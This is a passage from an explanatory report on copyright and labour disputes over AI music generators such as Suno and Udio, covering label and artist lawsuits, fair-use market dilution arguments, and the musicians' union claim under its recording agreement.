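| Sony | Udio, since June 2024 | Training on Sony's recordings | The court refused to add more recordings |
| Sony | Udio, since July 2026 | Thousands more recordings | Sony filed after that refusal |
| Independent artists | Suno, since October 2025 | Recordings, lyrics and voiceprints | Proposed class action in Illinois |
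| Jason Isbell and other musicians | Suno | Use of musicians' identities | Proposed class action in Massachusetts |

Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno because the judge wanted the extra recordings in a parallel case, not an amended one, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, as Complete Music Update's *Damages in major label lawsuit against Suno could top $9 billion* (2026) explains. The maximum is $84 million for 560 recordings and just over $9 billion for 60,202, which is 30 years of Suno's revenue at the rate it reported in February. At the usual legal minimum of $750 a work, damages for the 60,202 recordings would be about $45 million, or less than two months of revenue. This wide range gives both sides a reason to settle.

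According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026), Suno admits that it took training audio from YouTube with the downloading program YT-DLP. It says that training is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission, and accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights. The labels also claim that Suno broke through a technical lock, YouTube's "rolling cipher". Because that claim concerns how Suno got the recordings, Suno could lose on it even if the court finds that training is fair use.

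The independent artists have less money behind them and somewhat different losses. The plaintiffs in Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2025) include a Chicago firefighter who sings in an R&B band, a father and son who record at home, and Magnus Fiennes, who composes for the BBC series *Death in Paradise*. They say that Suno competes with them for sync licences, library music, streaming and commissions. They also argue that copying recordings to train a model is illegal even if no output resembles a particular song. The American Dollar's suit over lost licensing income raises similar points.

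Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* describes a different complaint, that Suno extracts and exploits the attributes that identify a musician. That claim could matter to musicians who own no copyrights. A session singer who gave up all rights in a recording may still have rights in their own voice, depending on the state.

### The argument over market dilution

American judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The last factor is easy to apply when a generator returns a near-copy of a song, but much harder when it produces millions of tracks that don't resemble any particular song.

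Market dilution is the theory that copyright harm includes the sales a composer loses when software trained on their tracks fills the market with cheap music of the same type, even if nobody copied a melody. Opponents argue that copyright has never protected anyone from competition. They compare the software to a conservatory, which also trains people on existing music and whose graduates compete with the musicians they studied.

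Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed in 2025 about training AI on copyrighted works, in cases about books. William Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well. WBHM's *In a first-of-its-kind decision* reports that his ruling left room for training on copyrighted works if the company obtains its copies lawfully. Vince Chhabria called the comparison "inapt", according to Wallis, a lawyer writing for the firm Munck Wilson, because it played down harm to the market, which Chhabria considers the most important factor. Chhabria still ruled for Meta because of the evidence in that case.

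In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the fair use defense of Ross Intelligence, an AI company that had copied Thomson Reuters' material to build a competing legal search tool (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, 2026). The court distinguished that tool from generative AI (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, November 2026), so the decision doesn't settle the Suno case. Suno says the labels' first suit may determine whether the dilution theory holds (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026).

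If the judge follows Chhabria, the labels will need proof of harm, and the evidence in the last two sections only partly helps them. Dilution looks strongest for library music and weakest for famous recordings, but the suit closest to a ruling concerns the catalogues of Universal and Sony. The judge could reject dilution based on the evidence about hit records, which would leave library composers with an unhelpful precedent when they bring their own cases.

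### Session players and their union

A session bassist usually owns neither the song copyright nor the recording copyright, so a label can license the recording to an AI company without the bassist's consent. On Udio's planned Starstruck service, for example, featured artists and songwriters can opt in, but the session players on their recordings apparently have no such choice. Any protection these players have comes mainly from union contracts.

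The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), which represents players in the US and Canada, sued Universal and Warner in June 2026 over their deals with Suno and Udio. The union's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* relies on Article 21(a) of its recording agreement. The article covers records made under union agreements since January 1954. If a label uses one "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement", it has to notify the union and pay the musicians what they would have earned if they had recorded it for that purpose. For example, if a song from an album is used in a film, the players get what the union's film agreement would pay for a film session.

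No AFM agreement sets a rate for recording music to train a generator, and the main dispute in the case is whether the labels owe musicians payment anyway. The union says that training is plainly a new purpose, so the labels owe notice and payment. Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* reports that Universal calls the clause "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision", meaning that it applies only where another agreement supplies a rate. Warner accuses the union of using the court to gain an advantage in contract talks that already cover AI.

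Universal's reading fits the payment formula better, since the formula needs a figure from somewhere. The union has a stronger case on notice, because the duty to say which recordings went to whom doesn't depend on a rate. The union says neither label has told it anything. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) reports that in September the judge was considering the labels' requests to dismiss the case. If the case continues, the union could obtain the confidential deals.

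An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of formula matters. Suppose a licence brings a label $20 million a year for 500,000 recordings, or $40 each. If a tenth goes to session players and five of them played on each record, each player gets 80 cents per recording. Someone who played on 200 of them receives $160 a year. If the label instead owed every player a full session fee of $400 per recording, it would owe $1 billion, far more than the licence is worth. Neither outcome is a plausible settlement, because the first would make little difference to players and labels would have a strong reason to resist the second.

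Even a complete victory would compensate players for old recordings, not for lost sessions. A veteran who played on hundreds of albums would benefit, but a young guitarist who has lost demo work to an accompaniment tool would get nothing. The clause also concerns records, so it wouldn't apply to a touring show that replaces its string section with generated parts. In film and television, the AFM's 2024 agreement with the Hollywood studios added terms on AI, but they bind only the companies that signed it and not, for example, a video editor who uses Suno at home.

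### Which tools the rules favour

American copyright law favours performance-based tools. Musicians own more of a song when more of their own playing and writing remains audible in it. A musician can register a real guitar part in a session file, but the lyrics may be the only part of a prompted song that can be registered. Users who can't play object that this rewards technique over imagination, and their best argument is Allen's comparison with a camera. Photographers don't draw what they photograph, but the law treats them as authors because they choose the angle, exposure and moment. The Copyright Office says it may reach a different conclusion if generators come to give users that kind of control over a song.

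Consent rules favour tools trained with permission, which are not always performance-based. Any such rule favours small models that musicians train on their own recordings, as they can with RAVE, over accompaniment systems trained on a million songs. A strict duty to license could help the largest full-song generators, because Suno can afford record-company deals that a university laboratory can't. AI companies usually warn that such a duty would hold back the technology. Chhabria answered that companies that really need copyrighted works will find a way to pay for them.

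Musicians object to licensing because whoever owns the recordings usually gets the money and makes the decision. PMA members might be paid when their work trains models that could replace them, but the AFM says its members' work has already been used this way without payment. None of the rules described here distinguishes between a model that writes a bass line under a guitarist's riff and one that writes the whole song. A licensed accompaniment tool can take as much work from a bassist as an unlicensed one.
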